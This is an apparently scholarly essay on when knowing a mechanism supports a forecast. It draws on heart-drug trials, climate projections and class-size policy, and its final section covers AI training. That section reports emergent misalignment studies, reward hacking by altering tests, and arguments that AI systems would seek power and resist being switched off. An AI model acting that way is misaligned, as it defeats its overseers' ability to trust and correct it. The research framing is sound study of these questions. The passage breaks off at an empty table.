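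Earman and Roberts (1999) argue in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos* that nobody has an acceptable account of how to save ceteris paribus laws from triviality. Hausman's conditions may not specify exactly what a vague law means, but they give people something to check, which Tom and his neighbour lack.

### How Marx's law does

Marx's law of the tendency of the rate of profit to fall does best at limiting the excuses available when the rate does not fall. Marx named the main counteracting influences himself, and economists can measure working hours, wages and the price of machines without looking at profits. The law passes this test only partly, because he called his list "the most general" influences and said that he could have named many others.

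Marx's law is also lawlike in one respect, because he gives a reason for firms to keep adding machinery. But if *s*/*v* stays the same and *c* grows relative to *v*, the rate of profit must fall as a matter of arithmetic, and no observation could refute that.

Marx's law of the falling rate of profit does badly on reliability, because the American rate of profit drifted down for some decades and up for others while capital per worker kept rising. It does worse on refinement. Adding the condition that real wages stay the same should make the law more accurate, but under that condition the rate of profit rises instead of falling, both in Okishio's theorem and in the American figures.

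Economists cannot isolate an economy in a laboratory, so the best remaining test is to compare countries. Marx predicted that the rate of profit would be higher in less developed countries, and gives an example in which it is 40% in a less developed country and 20% in a more developed one. But he also says that the difference could disappear or even reverse if workers in the less developed country were less productive, so an economist would have to measure their productivity before comparing rates of profit.

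The evidence therefore does not support the claim that mechanisation by itself pushes the rate of profit down. It is easier to defend a conditional forecast that the rate of profit will fall if the value of capital per worker rises and workers keep the same share of the value they add. To use this forecast, a forecaster has to predict wages and the price of machines, and the law doesn't help with either.

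### What an informative claim commits someone to

To make his claim informative, Tom has to do several things before he sees the results. He has to name a comparison in which garlic should make a difference and say which way the difference will go. He also has to say what could hide the difference, including anything garlic itself might cause, and how somebody who didn't know the results could detect those obstacles.

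Suppose Tom says that if he is right, there is a 90% chance that the people who eat garlic will recover at least half a day sooner on average than the others. Suppose also that if garlic does nothing, chance would still produce such a gap 10% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, seeing the gap multiplies the odds that he is right by 90/10, or 9, and not seeing it divides them by 9. If he won't say that any result is more likely when he is right than when he is wrong, no result can change the odds.

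Tom may still offer an excuse if the gap doesn't appear, perhaps that the garlic was stale and had lost whatever fights colds. His neighbour can check this if Tom said beforehand how to recognise stale garlic and kept a few cloves from the batch.

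## When knowing a mechanism has supported a forecast

Tom can find out whether garlic shortens colds by running his experiment, but people who appeal to a mechanism usually want an answer before anyone has run one. Cardiologists, climate scientists and school reformers have all made forecasts from mechanisms, and in each case somebody later compared the forecast with what happened.

### Drugs that steadied the heart

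After a heart attack, many people have extra heartbeats that start early, in the heart's main pumping chambers. Patients with these beats die at about four times the rate of those without them. In the 1980s, many cardiologists believed that an extra beat could set off fibrillation, disordered electrical activity that stops the heart from pumping. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress extra beats by blocking the channels through which sodium enters heart cells. Many doctors concluded that the drugs would prevent sudden deaths, and prescribed them.

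DeMets and Friedman describe in *The Data Monitoring Experience in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* how researchers tested this forecast. They first gave the drugs to every patient, then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% to stay on the drug or get a placebo. The drug had therefore already had the effect doctors expected on extra beats in everyone who entered the comparison. The researchers planned for 4,400 patients and hoped to detect a 30% fall in sudden deaths. They were confident enough to plan a statistical test for benefit only, but the trial's monitoring board added a warning line for harm.

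By September 1988, 3 patients had died suddenly in one group and 19 in the other. The board had chosen not to know which group was which, and it thought 22 deaths were too few to act on. In April 1989 it recommended stopping encainide and flecainide, when about 15% of the deaths that the researchers had expected over the whole trial had occurred.

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
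| Patients | 755 | 743 |
| Deaths and cardiac arrests | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |
| – from disturbed rhythm | 43 | 16 |
| – from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| – from other causes | 3 | 5 |

The 63 and the 26 in DeMets and Friedman's table, which people often quote as deaths, include patients whom doctors revived after a cardiac arrest, seven on the drugs and one on placebo. Without them, there were 56 deaths on the drugs and 25 on placebo. On either count, the total for the drugs was more than twice the total for placebo.

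The researchers went on to test a third drug, moricizine, and this time they also used a placebo in the first two weeks of treatment. In those two weeks, 17 patients died suddenly on moricizine and 3 on placebo.

### What else the drugs did

Blocking sodium also slows the electrical signal that spreads each heartbeat. Normally the signal dies out when it meets tissue that has just fired and cannot yet fire again. Where the heart muscle is short of blood, however, the signal may creep round the damaged part and return after the tissue has recovered, setting it off again. Cardiologists call this re-entry, and it can lead to fibrillation. A signal with speed *v* takes *L*/*v* to go round a loop of length *L*, so re-entry requires

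*L*/*v* > *r*

where *r* is the time the tissue needs to recover.

Martinez-Navarro, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Electrophysiological and anatomical factors determine arrhythmic risk in acute myocardial ischaemia*, simulated this on a computer. Halving the sodium current slowed the signal in blood-starved tissue from 42.9 to 30.8 centimetres a second. Round an 8-centimetre loop, the trip would then take 0.26 seconds instead of 0.19. If the tissue needed 0.22 seconds to recover, the signal would die out without the drug and re-enter with it. (The loop and the recovery time are invented.)

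But the drugs also lengthen the recovery time, which makes re-entry harder. The net effect depends on the sizes of the two changes, as with Marx's machinery and the rate of profit. In the simulations, halving the sodium current made re-entry more likely when the extra beat began in the right side of the heart and less likely when it began in the left. The simulations show one way the drugs could have killed people, but they don't establish that the deaths happened this way. The researchers estimated that flecainide would block only about 25% of the current even at five times its usual maximum concentration in the blood.

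Evidence from the patients also supports this explanation. *The Clinical Safety and Efficacy of Sodium Channel Blocker Therapy* reports that the drugs multiplied the risk of death by 8.7 in patients with non-Q-wave heart attacks and by 1.7 in those with Q-wave heart attacks. Cardiologists associate the non-Q-wave type with muscle that is alive but still short of blood. When researchers later counted the trial's events again, the total of sudden deaths and non-fatal signs of poor blood supply was almost the same in each group, 131 on the drugs and 129 on placebo. But 55 of these events were fatal on the drugs and 17 on placebo, so the drugs seem to have made survivable episodes fatal. A shortage of blood is the leading explanation but may not be a complete one, since Packer, Munger and colleagues (1997), in *Mechanism of lethal proarrhythmia observed in the cardiac arrhythmia suppression trial*,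 also considered how adrenaline and similar substances change the way the drug binds.

### Did the doctors know a mechanism?

The philosopher Jeremy Howick uses the trial to argue that reasoning from mechanisms can be fatal when people understand the mechanisms poorly. Leefmann (2021), in *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?*, contrasts this with Bennett Holman's account, in which experts disagreed from the start. Bernard Lown, a leading supporter of the theory that extra heartbeats trigger sudden death, had warned that only a minority of patients needed treatment. Holman says that drug companies supported the cardiologist who led the conference on how to test such drugs, and that this cardiologist kept critics of the theory from getting a proper discussion. The companies then promoted the theory to doctors.

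Holman shows that doctors had less reason for confidence than they thought, which makes the forecast look worse. They knew that the drugs suppressed extra beats, but they were guessing that this would save lives. The guess was supported mainly by a correlation, and a badly damaged heart could cause both the extra beats and the deaths. Zhao, Pham and Vincent (2026), in *Mechanism Plausibility in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, use the example of a barometer, which helps people predict the weather but does not produce it, so moving the needle would not change the weather.

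The trial was consistent with the tendency claim, since the drugs did suppress the beats, but the conditional forecast was wrong even about the direction of the difference.

Doctors then drew a broad forecast from the trial itself. Karakasis, Grigoriou and colleagues (2026), in *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, argue that doctors came to avoid flecainide in almost everyone with a damaged or abnormal heart, though the trial had covered only people who had had a heart attack. Over a third of them had received no treatment to reopen or bypass their arteries. In later records from one American hospital group, patients with seriously narrowed arteries did worse on drugs of flecainide's class than on an alternative, sotalol, while selected patients with milder narrowing showed no increase in deaths. Doctors chose which drug each patient received, so this evidence is weaker than a randomised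 comparison, but the pattern is what one would expect if the harm depends on blood supply.

### Warming, given the emissions

Greenhouse gases absorb some of the heat that the Earth's surface gives off, so the planet loses less energy than it receives until it warms up. Climate scientists call the imbalance that a change creates its forcing. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air gives a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre. The forcings from different gases, and from the fine particles that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, roughly add together.

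In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature, published from 1970 to 2001, with the temperatures measured after each was published. They also analysed a projection from 2007, but left it out of the main count because ten years was too short a period to show much. They called a projection consistent with the measurements if the 95% confidence interval for the difference included zero, and ten of the 17 were consistent.

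A projection can fail this test because the scientists misunderstood the climate or because they expected the wrong emissions. Suppose carbon dioxide is the only influence, and each doubling warms the surface by 1.8°C. If the concentration goes from *C*₀ to *C*₁, the warming is

1.8 × log₂(*C*₁/*C*₀)

A rise from 330 to 415 parts per million would then cause about 0.6°C of warming. A modeller who had the physics exactly right but expected 450 parts per million would have forecast about 0.8°C, a third too much. According to RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, some early modellers did expect 450 by 2020.

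Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing:

3.7 × change in temperature / change in forcing

This measure gives the warming a doubling of carbon dioxide would produce, and it doesn't depend on guessing emissions correctly. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations.

| | Passed after allowing for forcings | Failed after allowing for forcings |
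|---|---|---|
| Matched the observed warming | 9 | 1 |
| Did not match the observed warming | 5 | 2 |

James Hansen and his colleagues published three scenarios in 1988. The middle one, which they thought the most plausible, is one of the five projections that agreed with observations only after the correction for forcing. It overstated later warming by about 54%, but its forcings also grew 27% faster than the real ones. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 gives about 1.2, so the model still warmed about 20% more than the Earth did for the same forcing. That gap is within the measurement uncertainty, and part of it may come from comparing air temperatures in the model with a mixture of air and sea temperatures in the observations.

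Mitchell's 1970 projection, which matched the warming but failed the second comparison, shows why forecasts should not be judged only by whether they come true. Several models of the 1970s left out the heat that the deep ocean absorbs, which made them warm too easily. They also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made their forcings too small. The two errors roughly cancelled. Perhaps for this reason, correcting for forcings did not improve the projections' average score, which was 0.69 both before and after, on a scale where 1 is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than assuming no change.

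The 17 projections aren't independent, since three came from Hansen's 1988 model alone. Wide margins of error also make it easier for a projection to count as consistent with observations. The strongest evidence that knowing the mechanism helped comes from the 1970s, when scientists thought the world had been cooling for decades. Extending that trend would have given the wrong direction. But knowing the mechanism did not guarantee an accurate figure. Rasool and Schneider's 1971 model projected far too little warming on both measures.

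Later evaluations mostly agree. In *Assessing past projections of global temperature change*, the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC, extended the old comparison by replotting some of the same projections against a newer temperature record that runs to 2020. It added no new projections. In 2023, Geoffrey Supran and two colleagues scored projections that Exxon's scientists had made or reported between 1977 and 2003, and judged between 63% and 83% of them accurate, depending on the method.

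These results are evidence against the view that knowledge of a mechanism supports only tendency claims outside the laboratory. Volcanoes, ocean currents and changes in the sun were all affecting the Earth's climate, yet most of the conditional forecasts were about right. Lawson could reply that forcing dominates the other influences over several decades, as in his example of rush-hour traffic. That seems correct, but forecasters can still rely on the mechanism in such cases, even if Lawson counts them as exceptions.

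An unconditional forecast also depends on how much coal people will burn, which can't be predicted from physics. Hansen's group therefore offered three scenarios, with high, intermediate and low emissions. When they called the intermediate one the most plausible, they were making a judgement about society, and much of their error came from that judgement.

### Smaller classes in two states

In 1985, researchers in Tennessee began the STAR experiment in 79 schools. They randomly assigned both young children and teachers to classes of 13 to 17 or of 22 to 25. In 1999 the economist Alan Krueger reanalysed the results and found that children in small classes scored about four percentile points higher after their first year, with a smaller gain each year after that.

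In 2001, the economist Edward Lazear proposed a mechanism in which a lesson stops whenever any child disrupts it. If each child behaves 99% of the time, independently of the others, a class of *n* children is undisturbed 0.99ⁿ of the time, which is 79% for a class of 23 and 86% for a class of 15.

In 1996, California offered schools money to cut classes in the first years of primary school from about 30 children to no more than 20. Politicians hoped for gains like those Tennessee had seen with smaller classes. Nearly all eligible schools joined within a few years, so researchers had few large classes left to compare with the small ones. The official evaluators found small gains at most, and could not be sure that the smaller classes had caused them.

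A school with 300 children needs 10 classes of 30 but 15 classes of 20. California's schools suddenly needed about 50% more teachers in the affected grades, and the share of teachers without full qualifications rose from about 2% to over 12%. In Lazear's model, if each child behaves 98.5% of the time with an inexperienced teacher and 99% of the time with an experienced one, a class of 20 with the inexperienced teacher is undisturbed about 74% of the time, about the same as a class of 30 with the experienced one.

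Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss the case in *Evidence-Based Policy* (2012). They argue that a small class helps only as one of a team of causes, and call the others support factors. A small class needs a capable teacher and a room to work in. The Tennessee schools had both, but California's had to recruit in a hurry, and some took rooms away from music or special-needs teaching. In a simplified version of their equation, a child's result is

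*y* = *a* + *bx* + *z*

where *x* is 1 in a small class and 0 otherwise, *z* stands for everything else that affects the child, and *b* is the difference a small class makes given the support factors. Because the Tennessee researchers assigned children at random, *z* was about the same on average in both groups, and the gap between them was the average of *b*. But that was the average in those schools. Nothing in the experiment showed what *b* would be without the support factors.

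Suppose, using invented numbers, that *b* averages 0.2 in Tennessee, while in California it is 0.2 in the half of classrooms that have the necessary support factors and zero in the rest. The average gain in California is then 0.1. If a quarter of the children there also get an inexperienced teacher who lowers their results by 0.2, *z* falls by 0.05 on average, which leaves a gain of 0.05. The missing support factors weaken the effect of small classes, while the hiring, which the programme itself causes, does separate harm. A planner who checked only whether the schools had enough rooms would miss the second problem.

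In 2009, Christopher Jepsen and Steven Rivkin found that smaller classes in California raised third-grade scores, other things being equal, but that in schools where most children were black, the decline in teaching quality offset some or all of the gain. So the Tennessee mechanism apparently still operated in California. California's small classes were also nearly as big as Tennessee's ordinary ones, so a careful forecaster would have expected a different gain even with excellent teachers.

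### Conditions for forecasting from a mechanism

The three cases suggest which conditions must hold for knowledge of a mechanism to support a forecast, and the table gives a judgement on each.

| Condition | Heart drugs | Climate projections | Classes in California |
|---|---|---|---|
| One influence dominates | No, the state of the heart mattered as much | Yes, over several decades | No, the teacher mattered too |
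| People know how the causes combine | No | Roughly, since forcings add | No |
| People can measure the inputs | Extra beats yes, blood supply less well | Gases yes, particles only roughly | Yes |
| The arrangement stays stable | No, the drug changed how the heart responded | Largely | No, the programme changed who was teaching |
| Few unknown causes offset the effect | No | Apparently | The main ones could have been foreseen |

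A forecaster doesn't always need all five. The person with two winches and a crate had no dominant cause, but she knew every force and how to add them. With Mill's lime juice, one cause was strong enough to outweigh most of the others. So a forecaster can manage without a dominant cause if she knows the rule for combining the causes and has measured the inputs, and she may not need that rule if one cause dominates. Stability is harder to do without, because the mechanism has to work in the new case as it did in the old one.

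A less precise forecast also requires less knowledge. Næss's planner only had to rank two sites, so she could ignore changes that affected both alike. The doctors also had to predict only the direction of the drug's effect, but they got it wrong because the drug itself triggered the mechanism that counteracted it.

Zhao and colleagues think a model without a plausible mechanism is usually fit to use only as far as someone can check its predictions against outcomes, and that a mechanism gives people something to reason from when an intervention is new. This seems right, but the heart drugs were new and had a plausible mechanism. People are most tempted to rely on a mechanism before anyone has had a chance to discover what else it does.

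The list could be wrong. It rests on three cases whose results were already known, so they can't also test it. Researchers could test it on new cases by rating each one before they saw the outcome, as they could for the claim that less open systems are easier to predict. The list would be useless if forecasts from mechanisms did just as well where the conditions were missing, and incomplete if they often failed where all five seemed to hold.

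The last condition is the easiest to abuse, since anyone can blame a failure on an offsetting cause, as Tom did. A forecaster could rate it in advance by looking at how often surprises have upset similar forecasts. For medicine, Michael Hay and colleagues estimated in 2014 that only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved in the United States. Some fail for commercial reasons or because the dose was wrong. But companies choose most of these drugs because they act on a known mechanism, so a cardiologist in 1987 who knew only that a drug suppressed extra beats should have expected it to fail.

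## Training dynamics and the behaviour of AI models

AI developers are better placed to forecast from a mechanism than the cardiologists were, because they wrote their models' training procedure and can rerun it with one thing changed and compare the results. Even so, their models have often surprised them.

### How training changes a model

A language model is a program that gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. The probabilities depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In pretraining, developers adjust the parameters until the model gives high probabilities to the words people wrote in a large collection of text. They then fine-tune the model on a smaller set of examples of the answers they want. They may also use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a grader scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers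 more likely.

Each adjustment is a small step. Suppose a model has only two ways to finish a piece of code, and one parameter, θ, sets the probability of the first:

p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ))

If a training example contains the first ending, the usual rule raises θ by η(1 − p), where η sets the step size. With η equal to 1, one step from θ = 0, where p is 50%, takes θ to 0.5 and p to 62%. If p is already 95%, θ rises by only 0.05 and p hardly changes. Training therefore has a larger effect on answers that had a low probability than on answers the model would probably have given anyway.

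A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so a training step that makes one answer more likely also changes others. Many parameter settings may produce the rewarded answers equally well and still lead to different behaviour on questions not seen in training. Nobody can work out from the training rule alone which of these settings a run will reach.

### Training and deployment as systems

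For Bhaskar, a system is closed if outside influences are absent or steady, its parts do not change internally, and the parts always combine in the same way. He did not write about training AI models, and none of the AI researchers below uses his conditions, so applying them here is new and rather speculative.

During fine-tuning, outside influences on the model are very steady, because the developer chooses the data and no user talks to the model. The model's weights change, but by a fixed rule. The difficulty is that the effects of training examples on behaviour need not add up, even though the weight updates do. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on mixtures of harmful and harmless examples. On some questions, harmful answers were most common at an intermediate share of harmful examples and became rarer at higher shares.

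So a training run can be closed with respect to one result and open with respect to another. The model's score on the training examples nearly always improves. Its answers to unrelated questions may differ between two runs that have the same data and settings but different random choices. (Fleetwood would still call the system closed if the average over many such runs were steady.)

Developers usually stop changing a model's parameters once it is deployed, so the inside of the model stays the same, but anyone can now type anything into it or connect it to other software. In terms of Karlsson's distinction between internal change and outside interference, a model in training is like the jury in the hotel, and a deployed model is like the vending machine in the railway station. Observing a model in training is therefore not much preparation for protecting it from outside interference after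 deployment.

### Drives and endpoints

Some writers think that mechanisms support much stronger claims about AI, because they expect one mechanism to prevail whatever the details of training. Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would have drives to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources. A machine built to win at chess, for example, cannot win if somebody switches it off. He defined drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

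This is close to a tendency claim in Bhaskar's sense, but the word "explicitly" makes it stronger, because it implies that the drive will be there unless somebody deliberately prevents it. Gravity pulls on a leaf even while a twig holds it up, though nobody put the twig there for that purpose. Some other feature of the system might likewise keep a drive from having any effect.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes the claim that power would help an agent achieve many of its goals from the claim that the agent will pursue power, which people often confuse. A million pounds would help Maria with most of her goals, but she is not going to rob a bank, because the robbery would damage her other goals. To predict that AI systems will disempower humanity, one has to show that they would care little enough about the consequences to accept them for the sake of power.

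In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but thinks the idea may be of limited use for prediction. Without knowing an agent's goals, one cannot always say which of its options gives it more power. He thinks the idea is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power.

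The best-known mathematical treatment, *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, uses "tend" in yet another way. Suppose a robot must choose between two doors and can end up in only one room. The left door leads to one room and the right door to a corridor with three. The rooms have rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to arrange these rewards, and in 18 of them the best room is behind the right door, which keeps more options open. The best policy "tends" to go right in the sense that it does so for most arrangements.

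The 18 and the 24 count reward functions, not trained robots. Engineers do not choose rewards at random, and training may not find the best policy for the rewards they choose. If they always put the 4 on the left, a well-trained robot will always go left. Turner and colleagues also prove that an action that tends to bring more power does not always tend to be the best one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further than Omohundro. In *Resources for Introduction*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they distinguish predictions that are hard calls from those that are easy ones. Someone who plays chess against a far stronger program cannot predict its moves, but she can safely predict that she will lose. Yudkowsky and Soares think the outcome of building superhuman AI with anything like present methods is an easy call, even though the path to it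 is not.

The title of their book is a conditional forecast, and endpoints can be easier to predict than paths. Climate projections were right about decades of warming without being right about the weather. But the prediction that a chess program will win is safe because people know what the program was built to do, they have seen it win thousands of games, and the rules forbid its opponent from unplugging it. Nobody has seen a superhuman AI, and its aims would depend on how training generalises, which is in dispute.

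In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu also write that the book lacks the evidence a reader would expect for the claim in its title. They have an interest in the matter, since their critics say their own work will destroy the world. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also thinks the argument depends on questions that remain open. Although these criticisms don't show that the forecast is false, they do show the value of a forecast with consequences that people can check earlier. A projection for 2100, for example, usually has consequences for 2040.

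### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Researchers can test how training a model on one task changes its behaviour on others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for programming help, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the assistant did not warn of it. When the researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code, such as how to make a quick buck, some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice. They called this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means roughly that a model acts against what its developers and users would want.

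How often the model gives misaligned answers depends on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's group had picked afterwards because the answers were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how a model behaves on questions that weren't chosen to show the effect.

Betley's group also trained models on two control datasets. One had secure code in reply to the same requests. The other kept the insecure code and changed only the requests, so that the user asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as a class on computer security. Neither produced broad misalignment on the standard questions. Since the second control had the same insecure code as the original dataset, the code alone could not explain the difference. Betley's group suggested that a well-meaning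 assistant might write insecure code for a teacher but not for an unsuspecting customer.

Edward Turner and colleagues, who reproduced the effect in smaller models, wrote in 2025 that experts surveyed before publication had found it highly unexpected. The experts' surprise is weaker evidence than a failed numerical forecast would be, but it fits the point that a person could know exactly how each training step changed θ and still have no idea that training on 6,000 pieces of bad code would change what a model says about Nazis.

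### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 models whose parameters are public, with two runs for each of the 12. They compared how each model trained on insecure code and a copy trained on secure code completed 240 unfinished sentences. One sentence began "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The copy trained on secure code completed it with "end the friendship", and the copy trained on insecure code described threatening the person with a gun.

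GPT-4o again became misaligned, but only two of the 12 other models did so in both runs, and both had over 200 billion parameters. Three more became misaligned in only one run. In most cases the misalignment appeared late, after the model had almost finished learning to write insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the skill at step 8 of 40 but was still aligned. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can usually avoid the problem by stopping training early.

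The kind of data matters too. Schreiber and Goldstein report that James Chua and colleagues got misaligned answers about 42% of the time from a mid-sized model, Qwen3-32B, after training it on bad medical advice, and none after training it on insecure code. As with small classes, the same cause had different effects depending on what accompanied it. But one attempt to add a counteracting cause failed. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared four models with different pretraining data, and all four became misaligned after fine-tuning on harmful advice, including one that had behaved much better than the others beforehand.

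Misalignment rates from different studies are hard to compare. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% for models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice, using 168 questions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) reports 16.67% to 35% across several models and subjects, and very few misaligned answers after training on good data. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that two models with the same rate can misbehave differently, and that the rate changes with the judge and with the score at which an answer counts as misaligned. Some answers that look misaligned may also just come from a model that has got worse at everything.

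*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a difference in answer length between two datasets largely explains why a few good examples at first seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. When the researchers matched the lengths, they could repeatedly make the model misaligned and then aligned again. A forecaster who knew the subject of the training data but not the length of the answers would have predicted the wrong result.

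### A mechanism found afterwards

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the mechanism inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, which broke the model's internal activity into 2.1 million components, only a few of which were active at a time. They compared each component's activity before and after harmful fine-tuning, then tested the effects of artificially raising or lowering the 1,000 components whose activity had risen most.

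Ten components had a strong effect on misalignment. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona". Increasing its activation in ordinary GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and decreasing it in the fine-tuned models suppressed such answers.

The explanation starts with pretraining. A model that has learned to continue all sorts of text has learned how villains talk. Fine-tuning on bad advice could make the component responsible for such talk more active, because this makes the bad advice more probable and so improves the model's score. The same component also affects answers about money, history and power, so those answers change as well.

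Wang's group found the same effect after fine-tuning on incorrect advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects, but not after fine-tuning on correct advice. They also found it in a different model after reinforcement learning, in which the grader supplies only a score. Because a score contains far less information than 6,000 written answers, this suggests that much of the pattern was already in the model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) supports this more directly by identifying the persona pattern before any harmful fine-tuning and then intervening on it, with random patterns as a comparison.

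There is good evidence that these components can cause misaligned answers, but weaker evidence that they explain every case. Wang's group searched for components that changed a behaviour they already knew about, and *An Emergent Mirage* reports that analyses of models' internals give only limited evidence of a stable signature. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, most of the features that changed had no obvious connection with alignment, although features linked to mockery, manipulation and roleplay rose in every model.

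One of Wang's results resembles Mill's scale, which registered a one-ton pull on a weight that did not move. When 5% of the training examples were bad, the toxic persona component was much more active, but the model still scored 0% for misalignment. Misaligned answers appeared with 25% bad examples in health advice and 75% in code. The researchers could therefore detect the tendency before it had any visible effect, which Tom could not do with garlic.

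### Causes that offset the effect

A model that learns to cheat in training may also become misaligned more broadly. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers did not intend, for instance by altering the tests a program has to pass. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported emergent misalignment from reward hacking in the kind of reinforcement learning the company uses for its products. Dubiński and colleagues describe how Anthropic greatly reduced this misalignment with inoculation prompting, which involved telling the model during training that reward hacking was allowed.

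In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained a model on answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and removed it after training, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When they put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before training examples of insecure code, the model learned to write insecure code but stayed largely aligned elsewhere. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, misaligned answers from GPT-4.1-mini fell from about 20% to about 3%.

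Tan's group think the instruction works by making the bad answers less surprising. If a model told to be evil already gives such answers a high probability, each training step changes its parameters very little. They tested this by teaching a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. An instruction that relied on one of these associations suppressed the trait only after the model had learned the association. A placebo instruction that mentioned code but not its flaws had no effect on misalignment.

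If this is right, inoculation is more like weakening a cause from the start than opposing it with a second cause. This matters to a forecaster because an opposed cause can reappear when the second is removed, which should not happen if the first was never strong.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues found that the misalignment often reappeared. They trained GPT-4.1 on false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that asked for false answers. Without the instruction, the model behaved well on other questions. With the instruction, 21.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned when another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them. In another experiment, an instruction with the opposite meaning to the inoculation prompt also triggered the behaviour.

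They tried two other remedies with GPT-4o. First, they mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of answers to the standard questions were misaligned. But when the researchers asked for the answer in a format that resembled code, the rate was 25%. Second, they trained the model on 10,000 helpful conversations after the insecure code. This reduced the rate with the code-like format to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without it. Wang's group had earlier cut misalignment on standard questions to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code.

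These experiments meet the demands that Tom failed to meet. The researchers named a hidden tendency, said what was hiding it, and removed the obstacle in a test that could have proved them wrong, and in one case nearly did. When the question looked like the training data, GPT-4.1 trained on the insecure code with a legitimate request gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o trained the same way did so only 0.3% of the time.

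It is less clear whether the tendency is active between such questions. Perhaps something always pushes the model towards misaligned answers and something else usually prevents them. Or perhaps training produced a model that has no such push until a cue appears, as an honest official may feel no temptation until somebody offers her money. The answers alone are consistent with both possibilities, so researchers would have to look at the components inside the model, as Wang's group did with their 5% mixture.

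### Forecasting a change from the data

Developers would like to know before training whether a dataset will cause trouble. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic proposed using persona vectors for this. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to make one. A researcher prompts a model to show a trait such as flattery, prompts it to show the opposite, and records the internal activity each time. The vector is the difference between the averages:

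v = (average activity with the trait) − (average activity without it)

She can then measure how far the activity for any text points along v. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the answers in a dataset average 5 on this measure and the model's own answers to the same questions average 2. Training on the dataset should then push the model towards flattery, while training on one that averages 2 should not. The Anthropic researchers reported that such measurements could flag data that would cause unwanted changes of personality. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues reported a related finding in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), that a model's internal activity on the test questions before fine-tuning helped to predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

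*From Data to Behavior* (2026) claims that neither people nor the best language models can reliably tell from a dataset what unintended behaviour it will cause. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), the largest test so far, largely supports this claim for language models. Chen, Lee and colleagues fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and checked for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. A forecaster had to estimate the probability that a particular failure would become clearly more common than it would after harmless fine-tuning.

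The researchers tested the forecasts on the five most capable models and on datasets new to the forecasting system. They scored them by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where the failure appeared than to a case where it did not. Random guessing scores 0.5. Leading language models, asked directly, scored between 0.48 and 0.65, and models asked to predict the effect on themselves scored 0.448.

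The researchers' own system scored 0.801. In it, a language model inspects the dataset and rates how consistently the data pushes towards a particular failure and towards bad behaviour in general. A simple statistical formula combines these ratings with how often that failure had appeared in earlier training runs and how often the model already showed it. The formula relies mostly on the general rating, as one would expect if much of the effect comes from a broad persona.

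The system's Brier score was 0.134, well below the 0.25 from always predicting 50%. A stronger baseline is to always predict 22%, the approximate share of test cases in which the failures appeared, which would score 0.22 × 0.78, or about 0.17. The system's score was about a fifth lower than that, a real but modest improvement that still left the outcome of individual cases uncertain.

The test also has the features that earlier cases lacked, since the system made its forecasts on unseen data and the researchers reported how every forecast turned out. But they judged misbehaviour by multiple-choice questions, used datasets of about 1,000 examples and did not study reinforcement learning. Using the forecasts to remove suspicious examples from real training data usually improved the models' results on the multiple-choice questions, but the researchers could not clearly establish any benefit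 in open conversations.

### Which claims the evidence supports

| Claim | Kind of claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
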